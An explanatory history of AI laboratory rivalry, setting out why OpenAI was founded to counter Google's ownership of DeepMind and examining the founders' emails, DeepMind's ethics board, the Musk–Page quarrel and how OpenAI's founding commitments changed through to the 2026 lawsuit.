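# Why OpenAI and other AI laboratories were founded to counter their rivals, and what became of their founding commitments

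## The laboratories, the order of events and the sources

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Eleven people founded it as a non-profit research laboratory in December 2015, with the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Google had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and neither he nor Musk wanted Google to develop it first, so they set up a competitor. They promised that it would have no shareholders to pay and would share its research with the world.

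In the decade since, the cost of that research has risen from millions of dollars a year to billions. OpenAI took on investors and later ordinary shareholders, several of its founders and employees left to start their own laboratories, and Musk sued OpenAI. Whether the founders reasoned well in 2015 is a separate question from whether OpenAI kept its word. Their argument for starting a laboratory could have been sound even if OpenAI later broke its promises, or unsound even if it kept them.

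### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most economically valuable work. Laboratories define it differently. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI reserved the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system that only equalled people would not qualify. The founders did not use the term when they announced OpenAI in 2015. They wrote of "human-level AI" and of systems that would equal people at virtually every intellectual task, without mentioning economic value. The wording matters because OpenAI later tied promises to AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new Principles that Altman published that year deal less with a future AGI and more with the present.

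Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it is the main source of their cost. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, explained its importance to Musk in a June 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. A laboratory can use a large cluster of processors to run many experiments at once or to run one very large experiment quickly. Sutskever attributed 95 per cent of progress to running large experiments quickly. He wrote that bigger clusters had not previously helped with this, so although Google could afford more experiments, a university group could still compete. After engineers learned to use hundreds of processors for a single experiment, he estimated, the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete grew ten- to a hundredfold. This was a problem for OpenAI because it relied on donations.

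Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to spend less time on safety because a rival may finish first. Even careful developers who would all prefer a slower pace may conclude that slowing down alone would only give away the lead. In its Charter, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It responded with the assist clause, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shared its values if that project came close to AGI first.

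The counterweight argument is that, since someone will build AGI, a more careful group should enter the field to match or beat a less careful one. The word "counterweight" comes from a February 2018 email in which Musk urged his colleagues to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as the only way to keep up with Google. He judged that even with Tesla's backing, OpenAI had only a slim chance of "being a counterweight to Google". OpenAI published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024).

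The argument has several parts, and someone could accept some of them and reject others:

- Someone will build AGI whether or not the careful group takes part.
- It matters a great deal who builds it first.
- The new group really is more careful than the leader, and will stay so once it has to pay for compute.
- Its entry does not make everybody else hurry so much that the harm outweighs the benefit.

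Race dynamics cast doubt on the last step, because a new competitor gives every existing developer another reason to rush. Someone can therefore accept that AGI is coming and that Google was the wrong owner for it, and still think that founding OpenAI made matters worse.

Open research means publishing methods, results and code. OpenAI (2015) committed itself to something close to this in its founding announcement. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and it would share any patents. Open weights means releasing a trained neural network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can then run and modify the model, though the developer often withholds the training data or the code. A laboratory can also publish a full scientific paper and keep the weights to itself. The 2015 announcement contained no promise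 about weights, so the later charge that OpenAI gave up "open source" has to be judged separately for research and for weights.

The announcement also survives in two wordings. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the day it came out for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. That copy says the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". On OpenAI's own page, the sentence now ends at "as possible". OpenAI may have edited the page later, or two versions may have gone out at the start. The word "safely" left the founders room to hold something back on grounds of safety, so the version without it reads as a plainer commitment to spread the technology.

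### People and dates

Demis Hassabis, writing for DeepMind (2019), recalled that he founded the company in 2010 with Shane Legg, its chief scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an entrepreneur who left in 2019. Google co-founder Larry Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind. Musk, who heads Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was friends with Page until they fell out.

Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, when he and Musk began to plan OpenAI. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same post at OpenAI. Sutskever came from Google, and Musk later said that hiring him was the key moment in the break with Page (Fortune, 2023). Dario Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic, which declared a stronger focus on safety.

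The main events run as follows.

- 2010: Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- 2014: Google buys DeepMind.
- December 2015: Brockman and Sutskever announce OpenAI as a non-profit.
- February 2018: Musk leaves OpenAI's board.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, with the assist clause.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a capped-profit company under the non-profit's control.
- 2021: The Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
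- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2023: Musk founds xAI, a for-profit competitor.
- 2024: Sutskever, who has left OpenAI, co-founds the laboratory Safe Superintelligence.
- October 2025: OpenAI turns its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.
- May 2026: Musk loses *Musk v. Altman*, his suit against OpenAI and its leaders.

OpenAI did not date the Charter, but The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as new on 10 April of that year.

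OpenAI devised the capped-profit company for itself. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and anything above that went to the non-profit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for the first round, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI said it sought these investors to pay for compute, talented staff and supercomputers.

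A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent of the new corporation when the conversion closed, a stake worth about $130 billion, and it appoints all of the corporation's directors. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), presented the change as a simplification that left the non-profit in control. Under the older arrangement, the non-profit was due all returns above the cap. It now has a share of all returns from the first dollar, plus a right to more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Which arrangement is worth more to the non-profit depends on how large one expects the profits to be.

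Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated assets for the purpose their donors intended. In May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*, 2026). The verdict therefore left undecided whether such a trust existed and whether anyone had breached it. Musk's lawyer said that he would appeal.

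OpenAI has given two explanations for Musk's departure in 2018. At the time, OpenAI (2018) announced that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his leaving would remove a potential conflict of interest. In a post of March 2024, days after Musk had sued, OpenAI said that he had wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, and that he left after the others would not agree. According to the post, he thought they had no chance of success and planned to build a competitor inside Tesla. The accounts are compatible, since planning a competitor inside Tesla would create a conflict of interest, but the 2018 notice did not mention the fight over control.

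### DeepMind came before the race

Broadly speaking, OpenAI was founded to counter its rivals, but DeepMind, the laboratory of the early 2010s, was not. People often summarize this history as a series of AI laboratories, each founded in response to its rivals.

Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis, aged 34, hesitating on a stage beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010 before he told the audience that his subject was how to build AGI. Some years later, after the sale to Google, IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that the idea was to create a kind of Apollo programme for AI, and gave the mission as to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else". The real Apollo programme was one side of a race with the Soviet Union, so the comparison could imply rivalry, but Hassabis seems to have meant the scale and single-mindedness of the effort, and he went on to speak of the more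 than 100 research scientists he had assembled.

Remarks like these name no rival, but that is weak evidence that competition was not a motive, since one would least expect to find such a motive in a public statement of purpose. OpenAI's 2015 announcement named no rival either, yet its founders' private emails from that year repeatedly name Google and DeepMind.

The order of events is better evidence. Musk and Altman were alarmed by DeepMind's talent backed by Google's money, a combination that did not exist until 2014. DeepMind's founders could not have been responding in 2010 to a contest that their own company would later lead. They may still have worried about who else might one day build AGI, but that is a weaker and more general concern than wanting to beat a particular laboratory.

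The correction matters for the counterweight argument because it shows that the race had a beginning and that joining it was a choice. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI for their own reasons, Google bought the company, and OpenAI's founders then decided that the right response was to compete. They could instead have pressed for regulation or tried to influence DeepMind from within, and it is fair to ask whether either would have worked better.

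### The evidence

Most of the evidence about the founders' motives comes from people with a stake in the answer. The emails are the best guide to what the founders told each other, because they wrote them before the lawsuit and mostly without an audience in mind. But the writers were recruiting, raising money and bargaining with one another, and the emails are public largely because the two sides in the lawsuit chose to release them. Recollections are weaker evidence, since later quarrels shape them. Musk gave his account of the break with Page in 2023, the year he founded a company that competes with both Google and OpenAI. Witnesses in court are under oath and face cross-examination, but they still rely on memory and usually have something to win or lose. Records of conduct, such as accounts, share structures and lists of published papers, are harder to distort afterwards, but they establish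 only what an organisation did, not why. For example, the 2015 announcement put the funders' commitments at $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own count in March 2024, the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. These figures establish a large shortfall but not its cause. Donors may have lost interest, OpenAI may have stopped asking once it could turn to investors, or the billion may always have been partly for show. Some evidence on the last possibility comes from a letter of November 2015, in which Musk advised Brockman to announce a much bigger number than $100 million, so that the laboratory would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

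## What interviews and biographies say about DeepMind and Google

Musk and Altman argued for a competitor partly because they believed Google would not take enough care to keep powerful AI under control. That belief is hard to test because people at Google and DeepMind disagreed with one another. DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight of their work, Page apparently thought the danger was exaggerated, and Google's managers could overrule the founders after Google bought DeepMind. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from interviews the participants gave years later.

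### What DeepMind's founders feared

Shane Legg was worried about AI well before OpenAI existed. In a 2011 interview, according to TIME, he gave a 50 per cent chance that someone would create human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind. He said the chance that humanity would die out within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5 per cent, maybe 50, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the problem, but he was uneasy about alerting more. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might be panicking in secret, and an arms race could follow.

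Legg saw a chicken-and-egg problem in trying to solve safety first, because nobody could make a system safe without knowing how it would work, and abstract analysis done in advance would be shaky. So although he took the danger seriously, he set out to build such a system. His co-founder Mustafa Suleyman later told Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) that he saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to reduce the technology's harms while keeping its benefits. *Ego, fear and money*, their article for the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. It reports that DeepMind's founders thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. OpenAI's founders reasoned about themselves in much the same way five years later.

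The timing makes it less likely that the founders said these things only to look responsible. Around 2010, talk of dangerous AI was more likely to hurt a researcher's credibility than to help it. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks with people to see how they reacted, and that many of them found the subject "completely bonkers".

The early investors had mixed motives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who wrote about the dangers of AI, introduced Hassabis to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Hodson cites a 2009 talk in which Thiel said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, would take too long to arrive. The Estonian technology billionaire Jaan Tallinn also held a stake, according to LittleSis, a database of business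 and political connections.

*The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, traces Musk's investment in DeepMind to a lunch with Hassabis at the SpaceX factory in about 2012. Musk explained that he wanted to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk, who had not considered this, sat silent for almost a minute, then decided Hassabis might be right. He put $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it. If this account is accurate, Musk's fear of AI came partly from Hassabis, whose laboratory he later set out to counter.

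### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues trace his decision to sell to the price of talent. In late 2012 the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, whose neural network had just recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy, auctioned themselves to the highest bidder. DeepMind dropped out early, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Hassabis concluded that a small company could not compete with such buyers and that he had to sell.

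Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, adds a more ordinary reason. According to *Book review*, a discussion of the biography on the forum LessWrong, Thiel stopped investing in late 2012 because he found the field too expensive and no longer contrarian enough. Hassabis disliked raising money and resented the time it took from research, and Google could credibly promise him enough compute.

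Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. DeepMind's founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use the company's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI it produced. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, offered the founders a bigger personal payout than Google did, but they turned him down. Metz and colleagues report that Zuckerberg would not accept the conditions. In Mallaby's version, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both accounts may be true, and in both the founders gave up money for something they valued more, but only the first makes safety the deciding issue.

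Musk was a third potential buyer. When he heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the deal. Isaacson writes, in an extract that TIME published, that the two men went to an upstairs closet during a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour on a Skype call with Hassabis. Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". The effort failed, and Google completed the purchase in January 2014. Reports of the price range from about $500 million to $650 million.

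Musk may have helped bring about the sale. He described DeepMind to Page a few weeks after meeting Hassabis, and the LessWrong reviewer, citing Mallaby, says Musk's boasting about his investment possibly prompted Google's interest. The same reviewer thinks Hassabis refused Musk's bid mainly because Musk, without Thiel, seemed unlikely to raise enough money for compute. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough without selling themselves outright, but both took billions of dollars from large technology companies, so it is not obvious that DeepMind could have avoided such companies in 2014.

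### The ethics board

Google did not confirm the ethics board when it announced the purchase. The public learned of it from a leak to the technology news site The Information. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* noted that the deal reportedly depended on the board, but said it was unclear what that meant in practice. Hassabis was relaxed about the timetable. In an early remark that 9to5Google reproduced, he laughed that his researchers were still playing Atari games, which they used to train and test their systems, but said they were on "the first rungs of the ladder".

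The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Isaacson, who calls it a "safety council", writes that Page had agreed to create it with Musk as a member and that it never met again. These accounts name five attendees: Musk, Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. The founders had asked for independent technologists and ethicists, but Page and Schmidt led the company the board was meant to oversee, Hassabis led the laboratory it had bought, and the other two were technology entrepreneurs.

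Mallaby's account suggests that it went no further because Musk was already considering a competing laboratory when he hosted the meeting. Altman had proposed one to him that May. By December Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and Hoffman was one of its donors. Hassabis was furious. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as saying that Hassabis believed he had invited both men in good faith and that they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him".

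That is reason enough for Google to have dismissed those two members, since a laboratory cannot let people who run a competitor inspect its plans. It does not explain why Google did not replace them and keep the board going. Three years after the purchase, The Guardian had asked Google and DeepMind several times who sat on the board and had received one answer on the record. DeepMind still would not disclose the members, the subjects they discussed or whether they had ever officially met. Meanwhile, senior staff publicly cited the board as one of the ways the company was trying to lead on ethics.

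### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

The founders then tried to negotiate for what the board had not given them. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) excerpts a May 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Parmy Olson about years of talks over DeepMind's legal status. One of the founders' ideas was a legal structure that non-profit groups use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

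Olson's sources were anonymous people familiar with the plans, and people inside DeepMind had some interest in presenting themselves as having fought for principle. But there is little doubt that the founders, who in 2014 wanted a body that could overrule Google, had one run by Google's managers in 2021. According to the LessWrong review, Mallaby describes marked tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who was more interested in nearer-term products than Page had been. Suleyman pushed harder for outside oversight than DeepMind's other leaders.

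Other attempts at oversight went no better. Schuett (2023) recounts in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that Google announced an outside advisory council on technology and closed it a week later, after protests over some of its members. In a review of Mallaby's book, The Wire counts both the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health care work and OpenAI's non-profit board among a series of failed experiments in governance.

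Google integrated DeepMind further in April 2023 by merging it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that the company wanted to speed up its progress and avoid falling behind. Hassabis led the combined group until August 2026, when, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he moved from chief executive to chairman. He also became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so he may have kept much of his influence. But with no independent board or separate legal structure, the founders' safety concerns had come to depend on Hassabis's personal influence, which he could lose in an ordinary change of management.

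### The quarrel between Musk and Page

Musk has given a simpler reason for distrusting Google. Fortune (2026) reported that, as the first witness in his suit against OpenAI, he traced the organisation's founding to a single insult from Larry Page. Page had called him a "speciesist", someone who unfairly favours his own species, for putting human survival above that of machines.

The most detailed version comes from Metz and colleagues, who place the argument in July 2015, at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in Napa Valley, California. Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner and began to debate whether AI would raise humanity up or destroy it. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, spoke in a whisper, and some of the more than 30 guests moved closer to hear. He said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one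 day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that in that case humanity was doomed. Page grew frustrated and used the word that Musk later called "the last straw". Most of the guests took the debate for another esoteric Silicon Valley argument.

Isaacson puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, also in Napa. The two-year difference matters because it changes what the quarrel could have caused. An argument in mid-2013 would help to explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind a few months later, but it could not have ended the friendship. Fortune (2023) quotes Page saying in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, and joking, in a 2015 book, about Musk's emails asking for a bed for the night. An argument in July 2015 fits the end of the friendship much better. By then, however, Altman had already suggested a rival laboratory,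 so the insult cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have hardened Musk's resolve.

The 2015 date has better support. Metz and colleagues interviewed two people who were at the party that year. The 2013 date seems to come from Isaacson, who relied heavily on Musk. There may also have been more than one argument. Isaacson writes that Musk raised the dangers of AI almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house and that Page was dismissive, and it would be natural for Musk to have merged several of these conversations in his memory.

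What Page said is harder to establish than when he said it. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk testified at the trial that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as the AI survived. This is much harsher than the New York Times version, in which Page expected people to merge with machines. Someone who thinks the best intelligence should win might be content to see humanity disappear, but might also expect humanity to be part of whatever wins.

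Ashlee Vance's 2015 biography of Musk gives an older and still milder account. The extract in Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk* begins with a dinner at which Musk confided that he lay awake worrying that Page might be building a fleet of intelligent robots capable of destroying mankind. Musk thought his friend meant well but trusted machines too much, and feared he would produce something evil by accident. By the trial in 2026, Musk was describing Page as indifferent to human extinction. Page may have said something worse after that dinner. Musk's recollection may also have become harsher as the story became more useful to him.

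Page's side of the story is almost entirely missing. His quoted remarks from those years concern his friendship with Musk, and his views on AI come to us through other people. Musk also attributes the break to an ordinary business grievance, testifying that Page refused ever to speak to him again after Musk hired Sutskever. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the speciesist story "oft-told", but the repetition should not make anyone more confident in it, since Musk is nearly always the source. He also told the jury that the only way to stop AI from killing everyone was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, and later acknowledged that his own AI company is for-profit.

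Guests as well as Musk remember him arguing with Page about whether machines might replace people, so the argument did take place. Vance had also published Musk's fears about Page's plans before Musk had a rival company to promote. Neither fact shows what Page meant to do with DeepMind, or whether a poolside remark affected how Google ran it. Mallaby's book needs similar care, because it tells the story of the double-cross from Hassabis's point of view. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

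### Whether the founders of OpenAI were right about Google

The belief was mistaken about DeepMind's own leaders, who had voiced the same fears as OpenAI's founders, and earlier. They made oversight a condition of the sale and then spent years asking Google for a structure that would have limited Google's power over them. Musk had reason to know this, since Hassabis was the one who first warned him about superintelligent machines, but he still turned against Hassabis. Mallaby reports that Musk began calling him an evil genius, on the grounds that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk's emails from 2016 are similarly hostile to DeepMind.

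A better argument was available to OpenAI's founders: Google owned DeepMind and could overrule its staff, even if all of them were conscientious. A later chief executive could also be less concerned than Page, or more interested in revenue. Musk made part of this argument on the Skype call when he objected to control by "Larry", and he later testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The argument does not depend on what Page said at a party. The failure of the independence talks supports it, because DeepMind's founders tried to remove Google's power to overrule them and could not.

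Hassabis saw the same concentration of talent as a reason for hope. He wanted the best researchers in one team, on the model of the wartime Manhattan Project, so that no competitor would press them to hurry. But the world would then depend on whoever controlled the team, which in practice was Google. OpenAI's founders proposed to remove that dependence by adding a second team, which would create the race Hassabis wanted to avoid. Their real disagreement was over whether the dependence or the race was the greater danger, and it would remain even if both sides trusted each other's intentions. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, in which case adding a second team did little harm. His reviewer on LessWrong is unconvinced, and thinks much of the book suggests that Musk and Altman started the race.

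Some critics would go beyond the argument from ownership and say that Google's commercial incentives made its assurances worthless from the start. The history of the ethics board gives them considerable evidence. Google accepted the board as a condition in order to secure the purchase of DeepMind, took a year and a half to hold a meeting, kept the membership secret and ended up appointing mostly its own executives. All of this happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so Google cannot blame it on pressure from OpenAI.

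The later evidence is less useful to these critics. In the LessWrong reviewer's reading, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT on a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Mallaby writes that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Five months after its release, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime", and Google merged its laboratories at about the same time. DeepMind later limited what its researchers may publish, also during this competitive period. Google put speed first in those years, as OpenAI's founders had feared, but it was responding to OpenAI's own product. Its conduct after 2022 is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done with no competitor.

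DeepMind's leaders had some say over their own work in the years before that, so "worthless" is too strong, but it is close to right about the legal position, because nothing the founders obtained in 2014 could bind Google against its will. The same objection applies to any laboratory whose owners expect a profit, so it justified founding a competitor only if the competitor had no such owners. Musk told the jury that he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and had settled on "an open-source nonprofit".

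## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other in 2015 and 2016

Musk gave the jury that explanation more than ten years after the event. The letters he, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever exchanged while setting up OpenAI show what they told each other at the time.

### Altman's email of May 2015

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he preferred that someone other than Google do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and guessed that it could hire many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers could earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces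 the email from the court record.

Altman argued that nobody can stop AI from being built, so it had better be built by someone other than Google. This argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can stop AI, and he gave no reason for that claim in the email, though he may have had good ones. If governments or researchers could have prevented AI, or delayed it for decades, then starting another laboratory would have brought on the danger that worried Musk. Otherwise, staying out would only have left Google to build it.

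Even if Altman was right that people could not stop AI, they may have been able to slow it, and a new laboratory could make it arrive years earlier. He wrote about who would build AI first but not about when. He also promised that the laboratory would "aggressively support" all regulation, which is in tension with his opening claim, since a government able to regulate AI could presumably slow it down. He did not explain what was wrong with Google, but Musk, who had tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, would not have needed an explanation.

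Musk answered two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

### The plan for governing the laboratory

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a five-point plan. The laboratory's mission would be to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he described as the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it was not obvious. Researchers would get a competitive salary and a stake in Y Combinator, so their wealth would not depend on what they built, which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict between their interests and the world's. Musk replied "Agree on all" that night.

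Altman did not explain why individual empowerment would be safe, but Brockman did the following March, in a draft answer for a fact-checker at Wired. If many AI systems had roughly equal abilities, he wrote, the rest could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that he would not claim to have all the answers. His argument holds only if defenders can match attackers. If one person with a powerful system could do damage that a thousand others could not prevent, spreading such systems widely would make the world more dangerous.

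Altman's fifth point concerned a letter calling for regulation of AI. He wanted to release it once the laboratory was under way, when he thought more people would support it. The founders therefore had an alternative to competing with Google, but they put it off until they had begun to compete.

The plan also named five people to govern the technology: Altman, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The last three names are blacked out in the copy that Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* took from the first court filing, but The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives them. These three, who had fortunes of their own, could have outvoted Altman and Musk. Altman also thought that whoever ran the research team should probably not belong to the governing group.

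Little of this lasted until the launch. In October, Altman told Musk that Gates had not yet committed any money. He proposed that the two of them start a "Safety Board" and perhaps add three more members over the following year. He called the board the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, apparently by analogy with weapons that two people must unlock together. Musk replied that governance was critical and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

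By 20 November the plan was for a non-profit whose board would consist of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, plus two outsiders whom the board would elect by majority vote. The founders would therefore choose the outsiders, whereas five months earlier the plan had been for a group in which outsiders outnumbered them. Sutskever was also to direct the research, although Altman had earlier thought it better for the research director not to sit on the board.

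The plan still included a safeguard against dangerous releases. According to the email, which OpenAI published in 2024, the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This was more specific than anything in the public announcement three weeks later, but it applied only to release. The rule would not have helped if a system was dangerous during development, or if the laboratory's own leaders misused it. It also relied on the judgement of three people who all wanted the laboratory to succeed.

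### How rivalry shaped the launch

On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. He hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group that collaborated widely, and that people would start talking about humanity winning rather than any particular company winning. In the same email he called neutrality the best way to become a leading research institution. He seems to have been sincere about both the hope and the ambition, and to have seen no conflict between them.

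Musk approved of the draft but wanted two versions, one that would appeal to the general public and a longer one for recruits. He thought it would be valuable to have the public rooting for OpenAI. In the same email, he insisted on announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million.

Musk's preferred name, "Freemind", was also aimed at DeepMind. He told Altman it stood for the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", a reference to the ring in Tolkien's novels that gives its owner power over everyone else. He told Brockman that the name suggested "maximum freedom of action for humanity", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). Brockman and Altman preferred "Cogito", Latin for "I think". Musk said most people would not understand the Latin, but the people they wanted to hire would.

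On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Both drafts warned against concentrating the power of AI in a few hands, and neither mentioned safety. Musk, who wrote the first draft, told Altman that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent", and doubted that Brockman understood this. Historians of OpenAI often treat the announcement as its founding promise to the public. The promise may have been sincere, but the founders also had a practical reason to choose words that would appeal to idealistic researchers.

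On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman wrote that he had "just got word" that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counter-offer the next day to kill the new laboratory. He said DeepMind's people were cornering his recruits at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and proposed immediately raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a solid yes and offered to telephone anyone who was wavering. Altman replied that Sutskever had just committed, and OpenAI was announced that afternoon. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* takes the episode as a sign that DeepMind did not welcome the competition. The evidence for DeepMind's plan is Altman's report of what someone had told him, though it would have been surprising if DeepMind had not responded to its competitors' hiring.

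A few hours later, Musk wrote to the new staff that organisations they knew well outmanned and outgunned OpenAI by a ridiculous margin, but that OpenAI had right on its side. He said their most important task was to recruit the best people, and that OpenAI would prevail if they did that and kept to the right direction.

### Pay and DeepMind in February 2016

Two months later, Brockman asked Musk for help with salaries. OpenAI had first offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch it gave them all another $100,000 and asked each to promise personally to ignore counter-offers. They also received 0.25 per cent of Y Combinator's stock. Brockman was now offering new recruits $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX.

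Google and Facebook paid much more than OpenAI. Google was paying Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered one of the two best researchers OpenAI had not yet hired, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock each year. Another candidate earned $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock, and Facebook had verbally offered a member of OpenAI's founding team about $1.25 million. The one DeepMind offer on Brockman's list was $250,000, and the recipient thought he could easily have negotiated $300,000. On these figures, DeepMind, which Musk feared most, was paying roughly what OpenAI already paid its founding team.

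Musk told Brockman to offer recruits more. He wrote that either OpenAI would get the best people in the world or "we will get whipped by Deepmind". He added that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

He did not say where he had found this philosophy. The phrase may be his version of Hassabis's hope of gathering the best researchers into a single unhurried team, which is very different from wanting to rule the world. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) reports that Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis when the letters were written, called most of what they say about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" after they came out. He wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. He also accused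 Musk of abusing DeepMind's openness after it had let him into its laboratories, and Hassabis made a similar complaint about the meeting at SpaceX. De Freitas was defending his former employer, and by then he worked for Microsoft's AI division, but unlike Musk he knew the laboratory from the inside.

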